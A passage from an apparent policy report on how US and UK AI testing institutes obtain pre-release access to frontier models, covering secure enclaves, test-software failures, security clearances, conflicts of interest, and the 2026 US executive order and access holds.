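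Isaac and colleagues state without qualification that Google could not see the questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues, half of whom also work at Google, are more open about the limits in their technical paper. Google couldn't remove all its private code from the system during the project, so AVERI agreed to a setup that nobody outside Google could fully inspect. Google's services also signed and checked the report on the enclave's software. An enclave's protection assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't conspire against the user, and here the cloud provider was also the developer of the model under test. An institute with secret questions about weapons would want someone else in at least one of those roles.

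Size is another obstacle, because the pilot used a single graphics chip and the largest models need many working together. The 2024 team warned that the timing of traffic between chips could reveal information about the model. Charnock and colleagues noted in January that enclaves still required all parties to be online at once, which is inconvenient for testers in London and engineers in California. An enclave that blocks outgoing connections is also better suited to lists of questions than to an agent that needs a large simulated network to attack.

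The encryption itself slows the chip by less than 5 per cent. Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, though they give no timings for the 2026 pilots. With an enclave, an institute would face a code review instead of an argument about logging, and a new model may require another review if it comes with new code. That could be worthwhile for a small set of very secret questions, but it is unlikely to speed up the first connection to a large model for some time. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that use PySyft, and the results should feed into voluntary standards. A standard list of approved functions would be especially useful because reviewers could reuse it for every model.

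### What a new model breaks

Scripts can do much of the routine work of connecting testers, because that work doesn't depend on what is new about the model. They can create accounts from the list of named testers, set expiry dates, check the version label, send the trial questions and restart a run that has stopped. They can also send the fixed questions every morning and alert someone if the answers change.

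A new model may return its answers in a different form from earlier models. If it puts its reasoning and its answer in separate blocks and the old software reads only the first, the scorer will grade the reasoning and ignore the answer. The model may also be built to request tools in a new format. An agent that can't open a file because its request is in the wrong format will fail a hacking test it could have passed.

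Reasoning settings cause a subtler problem. Test software usually limits how much text a model may produce, and the reasoning often counts towards that limit. A model that reasons for longer than its predecessor can therefore reach the limit before it gives an answer. The problem is quick to fix once somebody has found the cause.

Faults like these are more dangerous than a crash because the test still produces a score, but the score is too low, and an institute could report that a model lacks an ability it has. Automatic checks can catch some cases by counting empty answers and failed tool requests, but someone still needs to read a sample of the transcripts before trusting the scores. This work must be repeated for every model, however good the permanent equipment is.

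Engineers could do much of the repair before the testing window opens. In the enclave pilots, each side could give the other a mock version of its secret, with the same form but invented content, so that the other could write its code in advance. A developer could do the same for an ordinary test by setting up a dummy endpoint that returns canned answers in the new model's format, including sample tool requests and reasoning blocks. The endpoint would contain no part of the model and reveal little beyond a file format that customers will see at launch. The institute's engineers could adapt Inspect to it a week or two early, but they would still need the real model to find out how slowly it answers and what fails under load.

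## Clearing the people who run the tests

The developer's engineers issue keys to named testers. Each tester must have the developer's approval and pass a check for conflicts of interest, and some also need a security clearance. People often confuse these three requirements.

A security clearance covers state secrets, but an unreleased AI model is usually a company's trade secret rather than classified information, so even a Top Secret clearance gives its holder no right to use it. Only the developer can grant that right, by approving named people for a particular test. The institute must also make sure that a tester has no stake in the result, such as shares in the developer or one of its rivals, or a job offer from either. Clearance investigators check finances mainly for debts and foreign ties that a spy could exploit, so an applicant with a large, legal holding in an AI company might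 pass easily.

| Check | Who decides | What it settles | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | The government | Whether the person may see classified material | Years, with continuing checks |
| Developer's approval | The company | Whether the person may use this unreleased model | Usually one test |
| Conflict of interest | The institute | Whether the person could gain or lose from the result | Until the person's circumstances change, or a different developer's model arrives |

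New staff at the US institute must declare their interests on a confidential form within 30 days of starting and again every year, according to a NIST job notice. In the best-known British case, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded the UK institute and now chairs it, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining, The Star reports. He was an early backer of the company, which was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023. By 2026 there was talk of a $900 billion valuation, so he probably missed a large gain by selling. Most testers have less money involved, but AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, and a recruit from one of them may have to sell those shares before testing its models.

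### Levels and waiting times

The relevant American clearance levels are Secret and Top Secret. Much intelligence material carries a further restriction called Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), and even someone with a Top Secret clearance needs separate approval to see it.

British departments start with the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), an ordinary pre-employment check of identity, work history and criminal record that doesn't count as formal vetting. The Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) is the lowest of the three main vetting levels. The next level, the Security Check (SC), allows regular access to Secret material. The highest, Developed Vetting (DV), includes a long personal interview and allows regular access to Top Secret material.

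The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts most US background investigations. In the clearance process, the applicant fills in forms, investigators check them, and officials decide whether to grant the clearance, a stage called adjudication. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives the latest official figures for vetting across the federal government. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers, reports DCSA's figures for defence contractor employees, which the agency gave to an advisory committee.

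| Level | Investigation only, all cases, April to June 2026 | Whole process, fastest 90% of cases, January to March 2026 | Whole process, contractors, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 57 days | 85 days | 197 days |
| Top Secret | 82 days | 148 days | 243 days |

The council groups cases by risk, so its figures for Secret include other moderate-risk posts and its figures for Top Secret include other high-risk ones. The last two columns differ partly because the contractor averages include the slowest tenth of cases. Adjudication is also slow for contractors, taking 126 days for Top Secret compared with 97 for the investigation. An institute bringing in a specialist from a private firm should probably plan for eight months.

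Investigations have become much faster. On the older measure, which leaves out the slowest tenth, the time for high-risk cases fell from 157 days in the summer of 2025 to 67 in the spring of 2026. But the backlog has begun to grow again, and the Performance Accountability Council warns that this could slow investigations. The figures are also inexact. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) put high-risk investigations at 60 days for the same spring quarter, a week less than the main report. GAO, Congress's audit office, cites a 2023 review which found that several of seven intelligence organisations did not accurately record how long clearances took.

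The British government publishes targets for vetting times but not the average times. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* reports that United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV), which does the checks, aimed to complete 85 per cent of CTC and SC cases within 25 days and 85 per cent of DV cases within 95. At the time of that investigation, it had been missing those targets since 2021. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2025), in *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, a written answer to Parliament, said the agency was now meeting all its targets. When an MP asked for the average time at each level, Jarvis (2025), in *Vetting*, again replied only that the agency was meeting its targets. The following April, Jarvis (2026), in *Defence*, explained that governments do not disclose detailed performance data.

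An 85 per cent target is less reassuring for a team than for an individual. If five testers apply for SC together and each has an 85 per cent chance of finishing within 25 days, the chance that all five do is only about 44 per cent, assuming their cases are independent. Even 25 days is several times longer than a one-week testing window. A Top Secret clearance that began when a developer offered a model would be far too slow even if it met the American target of 75 days for the whole process.

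### Which testers need a clearance

Job notices at the two institutes suggest that many testers don't need a high clearance, and some don't need one at all.

| Post | What the notice requires |
|---|---|
| US institute, cyber expert | A current Top Secret clearance with SCI access, already held when applying |
| US institute, technical staff, Frontier Assessment | No clearance mentioned; suitability check and drug test |
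| UK institute, misuse red team | BPSS; strong preference for people eligible for CTC |
| UK institute, security engineer | SC before appointment, with the institute as sponsor |

NIST explained that the work in the cyber post requires "immediate access to classified intelligence". The expert compares models' capabilities with the methods of real attackers and briefs senior national security officials. The Frontier Assessment notice covers tests of American and foreign models, including how well they work as agents. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists cooperation with AI companies on pre-deployment evaluations among the Frontier Assessment team's activities. So the US institute recruits for at least some of its pre-deployment work without asking for a clearance, which fits its duty to lead unclassified evaluations.

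The British notices follow a similar pattern. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* (2026), a job notice for people who try to break models' safeguards, reserves higher clearances for exceptional posts. The institute's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* (2026) makes SC clearance a condition of appointment for an engineer who would help protect the institute's systems. The stricter rule makes sense because an engineer with wide access to those systems could do more damage than a tester with temporary access to one model.

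Some tests therefore can't start until the staff have security clearance. These include marking a model's answers against secret knowledge about weapons and any work on the NSA's classified hacking benchmark. A team can start asking a model ordinary hacking questions without clearance.

### What a pre-cleared pool contains

An institute can avoid most of the waiting by keeping a pool of people who already have the clearances they are likely to need. Before any particular test is planned, each member completes the forms and interviews, declares financial interests, learns the site's security rules, and signs a general confidentiality agreement. When a model arrives, managers choose a team from the pool.

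The pool should be larger than any one team, because some members will be on holiday, working on another model, or unable to test a particular developer's products. Its core would be the institute's own staff, who know the software and can run a test from start to finish. The pool would also include specialists in other government departments, who would keep their usual jobs and help when needed, and some outsiders from universities and private firms.

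Keeping American clearances current has become easier. The government used to reinvestigate people every few years, but it now uses continuous vetting, in which computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records and alert security staff to anything new. DCSA stopped offering most periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026. Pool members should therefore not be unavailable for months while their clearances are renewed.

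Contractors told DCSA that an unresolved alert could stop an employee from moving to a new contract or a specially restricted programme, even while the same person continued in a trusted job. ClearanceJobs reports that they had no reliable estimate of how long such cases took. The institute could check for open alerts every month, so that it is less likely to discover one in launch week.

New recruits can often start work before their investigation ends. American agencies make a preliminary determination from the applicant's forms, fingerprints and a few of the most revealing records. This recently took about 11 days for moderate-risk posts and 24 for high-risk ones. Roughly 80 per cent of people being vetted could start work on that basis, though only about half of the agencies supplied data for that figure. A preliminary determination doesn't by itself give access to classified files, but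 it would let a recruit learn the test software and work on unclassified tests while the investigation continues.

### Borrowing people who already have clearances

The US government calls it "Transfer of Trust" when a vetted worker moves to a new organisation at the same level or a lower one. Within the Defense Department, this takes about two days. But the US institute is part of the Commerce Department, and the council doesn't yet publish a figure for moves between departments. Agencies are supposed to honour each other's clearances, a practice called reciprocity, but the GAO has examined weaknesses in the data on how consistently they do so.

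Lending a specialist temporarily can avoid some of this. The specialist stays on the home agency's payroll, and that agency confirms the clearance to whoever runs the test site. Nuclear tests are more complicated because the Energy Department has its own clearances for information on weapon design. A Defense Department expert with a Top Secret clearance may need further approval before seeing that information.

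In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute set up a taskforce that brings together agencies with suitable staff. The institute chairs the taskforce, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* calls Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). The founding members were the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's chief AI office; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 participants came from more than ten agencies.

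Between them, these agencies have experts on the taskforce's subjects, which include nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Members agreed to contribute knowledge, technical facilities and other resources, and to work together on developing new tests and attacking models. According to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*, officials from across government can join the institute's evaluations through the taskforce.

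This is the closest thing on the public record to a pre-cleared pool, since many of the people at these agencies will already have clearances. But an agency's agreement to contribute expertise doesn't guarantee that a particular chemist will be available when needed. The chemist's manager may have an urgent project and little reason to set it aside for Commerce's work. NIST has not announced how many people the member agencies have lent, for how long, or how quickly.

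A written agreement between the institute and each member would make staff loans more dependable. It could list two or three people for each subject, set a notice period of perhaps three working days, and specify who pays for their time. It should also name substitutes. Without these terms, the institute would have to negotiate for staff just as the testing window opened.

The UK institute has a simpler route because it draws some of its employees directly from British intelligence agencies. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in May 2026, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. According to the conditions in the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the institute also uses consulting contracts and secondments, in which another organisation lends an employee. Knowing how many people came this way would help show whether Britain has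 a real reserve or relies mostly on its permanent staff.

### Outside specialists at short notice

Some of the best testers work outside government. A virologist at a university may be able to tell whether a model has given useful laboratory advice or only a fluent summary of a textbook. A hacker at a security company may know an attack technique that no official has used.

The US government can appoint outside specialists as special government employees, who may work for it for up to 130 days a year while keeping their main jobs. They still have to follow conflict-of-interest rules. The British institute can hire specialists on consulting contracts. In both countries, a government body or approved contractor generally has to sponsor a specialist's clearance, so an institute must decide whom it may want many months before it needs them.

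The US institute already has one formal route for outside researchers, a national fellowship programme in which its Applied Systems team takes part. Applications open twice a year, in February and August. This schedule suits scientists planning research projects but doesn't help when a developer offers a model for testing at short notice.

Bringing in an outside specialist at short notice should take only a phone call and a choice of dates. The specialist would already have a contract, a recent declaration of interests and any clearance needed, and would have practised with the test software on a public model. Someone who has never used the software may spend the first day of a five-day window learning it. An annual exercise could keep specialists familiar with it.

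Specialists can also contribute without using the unreleased model. A biologist can write questions in advance, agree on a marking scheme, and train an AI scorer to apply it. During the test, the institute's staff can remove the model's name from doubtful answers and send them to the biologist to judge. The developer would then have fewer people to approve, although answers that contain dangerous instructions still need careful handling.

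The independent research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants to use as assessors could provide another reserve of cleared staff. Borrowing three cleared specialists from one centre would be a much smaller job than having it review the government's whole assessment.

### What each model still requires

Even with a well-run pool of cleared staff, some decisions have to wait until a particular model arrives. A clearance sets the highest level of material a person may see but doesn't entitle them to everything at that level, so someone still has to decide who needs to know about each test. The institute's test leader can usually decide quickly because the plan already shows which subjects the test will cover. A hacking expert doesn't need the biology transcripts, and the head of a team may need the findings but not a key.

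The developer then approves its own list of names. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers give access only to people who need it, vary that access by clearance or by the purpose of the test, and follow a checklist when someone leaves. They make the developer and the evaluator jointly responsible for screening the evaluator's staff. A government institute could do the screening and tell the developer who had passed, without handing over their private files.

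Developers may want to reject some testers, especially former employees of a competitor. Letting them object without giving a reason would be dangerous, because they could keep out the testers most likely to break their safeguards. Instead, the government and the developer could agree on a general list of testers every three months, and the developer would have to explain any objection then. The schedule for each new model would include only people from that list, and the developer would have a day or two to raise any new objections.

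Nationality limits can also change from test to test. The US institute employs only citizens. The UK institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas. An American, Xander Davies, was leading a red team there in May 2026. But according to the institute's careers page, the British government usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence for CTC or SC clearance and ten years for DV. The security engineer job notice lists five years for SC, so some posts may require more than two.

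A foreign researcher in London could therefore help attack an unreleased model but would have to leave the room when the team discussed secret intelligence. In joint tests, British testers count as foreign nationals under American rules, and some classified American material is closed to all foreigners, even trusted ones. The US export controls of June 2026 may restrict access further.

The institute must also repeat the conflict check when a tester moves to a different developer's model. An annual declaration might show that a tester's husband works at Google DeepMind. His job could make it improper for her to test a Google model, and his interest in Google's success could matter when she tests a rival's. An ethics official who already has the declarations can settle most cases in an hour, but only if testers have reported any recent changes.

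### Clearances leave with people

When a tester resigns, the institute loses the person's skill and a usable clearance. The next employer may be able to take over the clearance, while the institute has to start the clearance process again for a replacement. Neither institute publishes the share of its staff who leave each year, though leadership changes have been frequent.

*Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months as director of CAISI, the US AI testing agency, and that the head of NIST took over temporarily. In October, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials out of CAISI. They would stay in government and keep their clearances, but would no longer be available to run CAISI's tests in the same way.

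Three people are a large loss for such a small body. The US institute doesn't publish its headcount. If each employee cost $250,000 a year including overheads, and the institute spent its whole $10 million budget on staff, it could employ 40 people. It also has to pay for computing, so the real number is lower unless other agencies pay for some of the staff. At the end of September 2026 it listed six teams, none of which was hiring.

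The UK institute is larger, with roughly 100 staff, but it has also lost senior people. Its careers page describes Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. Pay is a difficulty. The Star reports that most staff can earn no more than £145,000 a year, and that many turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty", a phrase that suggests they don't plan to stay permanently. Unlike its American counterpart, the institute was still recruiting for its red team in September.

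Turnover determines how many spare people a pool needs. Suppose an institute wants 12 testers with Top Secret clearances and a quarter of them leave each year. It must replace three people a year, and if each replacement waits 148 days for a clearance, about 1.2 places will be empty on average. At the contractors' 243 days, the average rises to two. The institute could cover these gaps by clearing 14 people for the 12 places, provided that they don't all specialise in the same subject. If three people left at once, it would need to borrow cleared testers.

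Britain may also change the rules for developed vetting, its highest clearance. In April 2026 the prime minister ordered a rapid review of the whole process, led by Sir Adrian Fulford. The review covers cases where departments overrode UKSV's advice. Jarvis (2026) told Parliament in *Public Appointments* that UKSV provides the checks, but each department is responsible for whom it appoints and for the risks. If the review leads departments to take fewer risks, the UK institute may have to wait longer for some staff with developed vetting or do without them.

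### Expertise, nationality and independence

A small permanent pool could easily contain the wrong experts. For example, in the American cyber notice, NIST used a special hiring power intended for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates, but considered only people who already had a Top Secret clearance with SCI access. This saves months of waiting but excludes nearly everyone who hasn't worked for the military, an intelligence agency or one of their contractors. A highly qualified university researcher without a clearance couldn't get the job, even if willing to wait for one.

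Rotation can widen the institute's range of skills. Other departments could lend specialists for six months at a time, and the institute could change its outside advisers every year or two as new risks appear. Rotation works best with people who already have clearances. If every newcomer needs a new one, the institute will spend much of the rotation waiting, so it should start clearing the next group while the current one is still working.

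Excluding foreign nationals is a more serious problem in AI, where many leading researchers work outside the country where they were born. The best solution is to require clearances only for classified work and let other testers do the rest. Both institutes already divide jobs roughly this way. Foreign researchers can therefore test unreleased models in Britain, but not in the United States, where the citizenship rule applies to every employee. The US institute could relax that rule for unclassified research, though developers and security officials might still object to giving foreign nationals access to an unreleased model.

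Separating the work also has a scientific drawback. Someone without a clearance may design a test without knowing about an attack method that intelligence officers consider important. Officials who know about the method can sometimes suggest a more general question that reveals no secret. These officials need to review the unclassified tests regularly, or the gap between the two groups will grow.

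Permanent testers may also grow too close to the companies they test. They speak to the same engineers before every launch, rely on them for help, and may later want to work at those companies for far more money. The UK institute advertises that its staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These people know how models behave and where safeguards tend to be weak, so a ban on hiring them would make the tests worse. But they might give former colleagues the benefit of the doubt without noticing.

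American ethics rules already cover some conflicts of interest. They generally keep new employees away from matters involving a former employer for a year, unless the agency decides the work is important enough to allow it. Selling shares removes a tester's financial interest in a developer, but the tester may still have friends there or hope to work there. An institute could move its lead testers to a different developer every year or two while leaving the engineers who maintain the connection in place. Each new lead would need time to learn the company's systems but wouldn't have to defend the previous lead's judgements.

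Cooling-off rules for people who leave are harder to get right. The British government can restrict or delay former officials' new jobs for up to two years, depending on the post. Two years away from AI is a long time for a 25-year-old researcher, and a rule that strict could put good people off joining. A shorter ban could cover only jobs at developers whose unreleased models the person had recently tested, and last until those models were public and the test results published. If that took more than a few months, the institute should pay the person's salary for the rest of the wait.

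## Permission to test each new model

Even when every other step is complete, someone has to decide that a given institute may test a given new model. Until 2026 the developer usually made that decision alone. Since June of that year the US government has also had a say, partly through a formal framework and partly through orders and requests outside it.

Neither developers nor officials can easily commit to testing a model before it exists, because nobody can yet answer their questions about it. A developer wants to know how capable the model is and how firm its launch date is before giving outsiders access. Officials want to know what damage the model could do and who else would receive it.

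### The executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. In May, the White House had abruptly postponed the signing of a nearly identical draft after inviting top AI executives, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

Much of the order aims to protect government networks, hospitals and banks from hackers who use AI. Section 3 covers access to new models. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up two things.

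A model counts as a covered frontier model if it passes the threshold on a classified benchmark for hacking ability. The NSA director decides whether a model has passed after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department. Officials can share the results with developers and researchers if they think it appropriate.

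The other is a voluntary framework with three options for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development would count as covered. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and it can work with the government to choose those partners. The protections for developers described earlier apply to this access, as do limits on how officials use the model and what they disclose.

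The section's final clause, meant to reassure the industry, states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model.

The US institute has only a small part in this. The Commerce Department, acting through the head of NIST, is one of several bodies that the order's main agencies must consult on the design of the process. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that the May draft left the Commerce Secretary out of this consultation. The department is not among those the NSA director consults before designating a model, so a developer that has a standing agreement with the institute may still have to deal separately with the NSA.

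### Up to 30 days

The May draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days of access. BGR reports that some industry officials had pushed for 14, and the signed order set the limit at 30.

Under the order, the period ends when the developer plans to give the model to its trusted partners, which may be weeks before the public gets it. A government team that overruns could still have time to finish before the public launch, if the developer lets it keep its access. Breaking Defense (2026) describes the period less precisely, as 30 days before publication.

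The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government three days would comply with the American order. The order doesn't protect testers from the very short windows that Apollo Research and others have had. The European Union's Code of Practice sets a minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations.

Designation comes before access, and the order sets no deadline for designation. If a developer asks the NSA about a model three weeks before giving it to partners, and the NSA takes two weeks to decide, only one week of access is left. The developer can avoid this by asking while it is still training the model, but an early version might score just below the threshold and the finished one above it. The NSA would then have to reassess the model close to the launch.

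Developers also can't easily predict whether a model will be covered. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that developers can do little to challenge a designation, because the record is classified and the order defines no standard. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, lists the method of identifying covered models among the questions the order leaves open. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* criticises the secrecy of the benchmark.

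The case for secrecy is much stronger for the test questions than for the threshold. Developers could train their models on the questions if they were public, and some questions may reveal how real attackers work. The NSA could keep the questions classified but publish a rough description of what a covered model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help. Developers would then have some idea which future models to submit.

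*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a client note from the law firm Skadden, suggests that developers consider allowing for up to 30 days of government access in their release schedules. This is sensible for any model that is likely to be good at hacking. It would also help the institutes by giving them more time for testing.

### Anthropic's models in June

Within eleven days of the order, the government used a much stronger power, an export control directive that suspended access to two of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. The suspension applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's statement, reproduced in *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (Davison, 2026).

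Anthropic shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone, probably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality and so could not apply the ban to foreigners alone. *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* (Crosman, 2026) reports that the government was responding to a jailbreaking risk that Anthropic considered minimal.

The directive did not apply to every version. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers of Mythos kept their access to the preview model, including two American companies, the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was cut off, so an established relationship with Anthropic was not enough to protect a foreign public body's access.

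The government relaxed the ban in stages. *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, appeared on 27 June, two weeks after the shutdown. By late July the UK institute was running Mythos 5 in the hacking tests that went wrong, so the controls no longer kept British officials from using it.

The directive came with little warning, which is worrying for an institute. On its face, it covered every British tester. A team halfway through a test of Mythos 5 would have lost access to the model overnight, and no clause in its contract with Anthropic could have prevented that, because Anthropic had to obey the directive too. Foreign nationals working for a private evaluator in California would have been in the same position.

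A standing agreement can still limit the damage from a suspension by requiring the developer to preserve the institute's transcripts and settings, and to restart the testing window when access returns. Without the second requirement, a two-week suspension could count as two weeks of access.

### Who receives a model first

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview because the Trump administration had asked it to restrict the release, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report reprinted by ChinaTechNews. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC in July that the administration was now dictating which companies and other organisations could use the latest models. Developers had previously chosen them through their own programmes, Project Glasswing at Anthropic and Daybreak at OpenAI.

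A White House official replied that the government does not approve private companies' AI releases. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) treats the change as a shift of power from the companies to the government. The two descriptions can be reconciled because choosing a model's first users is different from approving its release. A company might have little say over who gets a model in July and still be free to launch it in September.

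An institute that tests models before release is by definition one of their first users, so the official's denial does little to reassure it. Limited previews also make "before release" ambiguous. If fifty companies already have a model, testers who find a serious weakness can no longer prevent all use of the model, but they may still be able to influence the public version. A standing agreement should specify whether the testing window is counted back from the limited preview or the public release.

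Permission to test a model is also separate from permission to use it for defence. CISA had to wait for Mythos Preview earlier in the year, but it wanted the model to help protect networks. Its wait is therefore weak evidence about access for testing, although it suggests that being part of the US government doesn't guarantee quick access. An agency that defends networks needs a model for months and may connect it to sensitive systems, so officials have more to consider before they agree.

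### The hold on British testing

In May 2026 the British government was still confident about access. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a parliamentary answer describing the UK institute as one of the few labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models.

Four months later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access. ITPro reported on 9 September that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Anthropic said in its announcement that only a set of American organisations had access, and that the company was working with the US government to extend it to others, including foreign partners. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it did not have the model.

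On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until the US had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan. The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, links the request to wider White House worry about the cybersecurity risks of increasingly capable models.

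The request may explain the Mythos 5.1 case. The timing fits, and the official told Politico that this had been the policy with "every new frontier model". But Anthropic declined to comment, and the British official confirmed only that the request existed. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) nevertheless states the explanation as fact, and calls the request an order. The institute had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shortly before its release on 3 September, so either the American review of that model was already over, or the policy was less consistent than the remark to Politico suggested.

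Kelly reports that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had launched on 22 September, before the story broke. The institute could then test the public versions as an ordinary customer, but customers don't get a version with reduced safeguards or a chance to suggest fixes before launch.

The hold ended on 11 October, when The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between two newspaper stories, but the real interruption may have been longer. If the same policy kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute, at least 32 days passed between the first report of the exclusion and the reversal, more than four times as long as a one-week testing window.

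The reversal, like the request, was informal. Butcher credits it to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and lists Google DeepMind, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, among the companies whose unreleased models the institute could test again. Neither the White House nor the two companies named in the original request responded immediately to Reuters, according to The Straits Times. A minister's lobbying can restore access once, but an institute can't rely on it when planning its next test.

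The hold may also reflect how American officials read the executive order. Under the order, the federal government gets a covered model first and "other trusted partners" get it afterwards. The official who spoke to Politico described the same sequence. If Washington counts the UK institute among those partners, every British test comes after the American one, which can take up to 30 days. No official has confirmed this reading, and the framework that might settle the question was still unpublished in September.

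### Voluntary or not

The framework is formally voluntary. The order describes what developers "would be able to" do, sets no penalty for declining, and explicitly disclaims licensing. The cut from 90 days to 30 suggests that the industry had some influence on the framework. In return for taking part, companies get benefits such as early warning that their model could be dangerous and help with choosing partners.

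Several lawyers and reporters doubt that participation will stay voluntary in practice. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the review windows, the tier of trusted partners and the clearinghouse for software flaws could become "de facto compliance expectations". Breaking Defense argues that developers cannot opt out of NSA oversight, because the order directs the agency to run its benchmark whether or not they take part. This is convincing for public models, which the NSA can test like anyone else, but the agency still needs developers to give it access to unreleased models.

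The dispute is about what would happen to a developer that refused. The order itself sets no penalty for refusing, but its ban on licensing applies only to section 3. A later clause preserves government departments' existing legal powers, including export controls. The June directive therefore didn't have to comply with the promise the president had made eleven days earlier.

The directive was a response to a jailbreak, and no one has publicly called it a punishment for refusing to cooperate, so it isn't evidence that the government penalises companies that refuse. But developers now know that officials can force a finished product off the market within days, and few will want to risk making that more likely by refusing. OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's apparent compliance in September both followed requests, and no order has been published in either case.

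"Voluntary" still seems a fair description for public release, since there is no sign that a company needs a permit to launch a model. It is much less accurate for early access, because the government appears to have a strong say in who, including foreign testers, may have a powerful model before the public does.

An actual licensing system would arguably treat both developers and institutes better, because it would normally have published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. Informal requests have none of these. In September, the UK institute had no official it could formally object to and no date by which to expect an answer.

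### A legal right of access

The most direct remedy would be a British law requiring developers to give the institute access to a model a fixed number of days before offering it in the UK. The law could define which models it covers, and it would remove some of the pressure on testers to soften their findings.

Such a law would work best against a developer that doesn't want to be tested. It would have been much less useful in 2026, because Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations and a duty triggered by a British release would not have applied to it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes the wider problem that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models and are outside British jurisdiction. A company caught between a British duty to share a model and an American ban on sharing it would almost certainly obey the ban, and might then delay or cancel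 its British launch.

A legal requirement could also reduce the access the institute gets. Developers now give it things that a law might not list, such as helpful-only versions of their models and advice from their engineers. A company that has to comply may provide only what the law requires. The law could set a minimum and leave the standing agreements to add to it, but some of the present goodwill would probably disappear.

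The government is in no hurry to give the institute statutory powers. When asked about this in July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). The tone had changed slightly by September 2026, when Narayan (2026) promised in a letter to the committee's chair to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but did not commit the government to any of them.

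Parliament has become more impatient. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for immediate action, though it is mainly about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. The business committee's November report is more relevant to the institute's problem. The ten gaps it identifies include no power of access, no requirement for safety evidence before release and no power to stop a deployment. The last of these matters because access alone doesn't oblige a developer to act on what testers find.

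The legislation already under way deals with breach reporting rather than access to models. Butcher reported in October that Narayan would announce amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten the duty of companies that run critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported in December that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted international principles to come before a dedicated AI bill. A statutory right of access therefore looks unlikely before Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and quite possibly won't come then either.

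American politics offers no quicker route. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines give neither institute a right to test a model. They could temporarily make access harder to arrange, because the new auditors will need help from the same engineers who connect government testers.

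### A duty to notify

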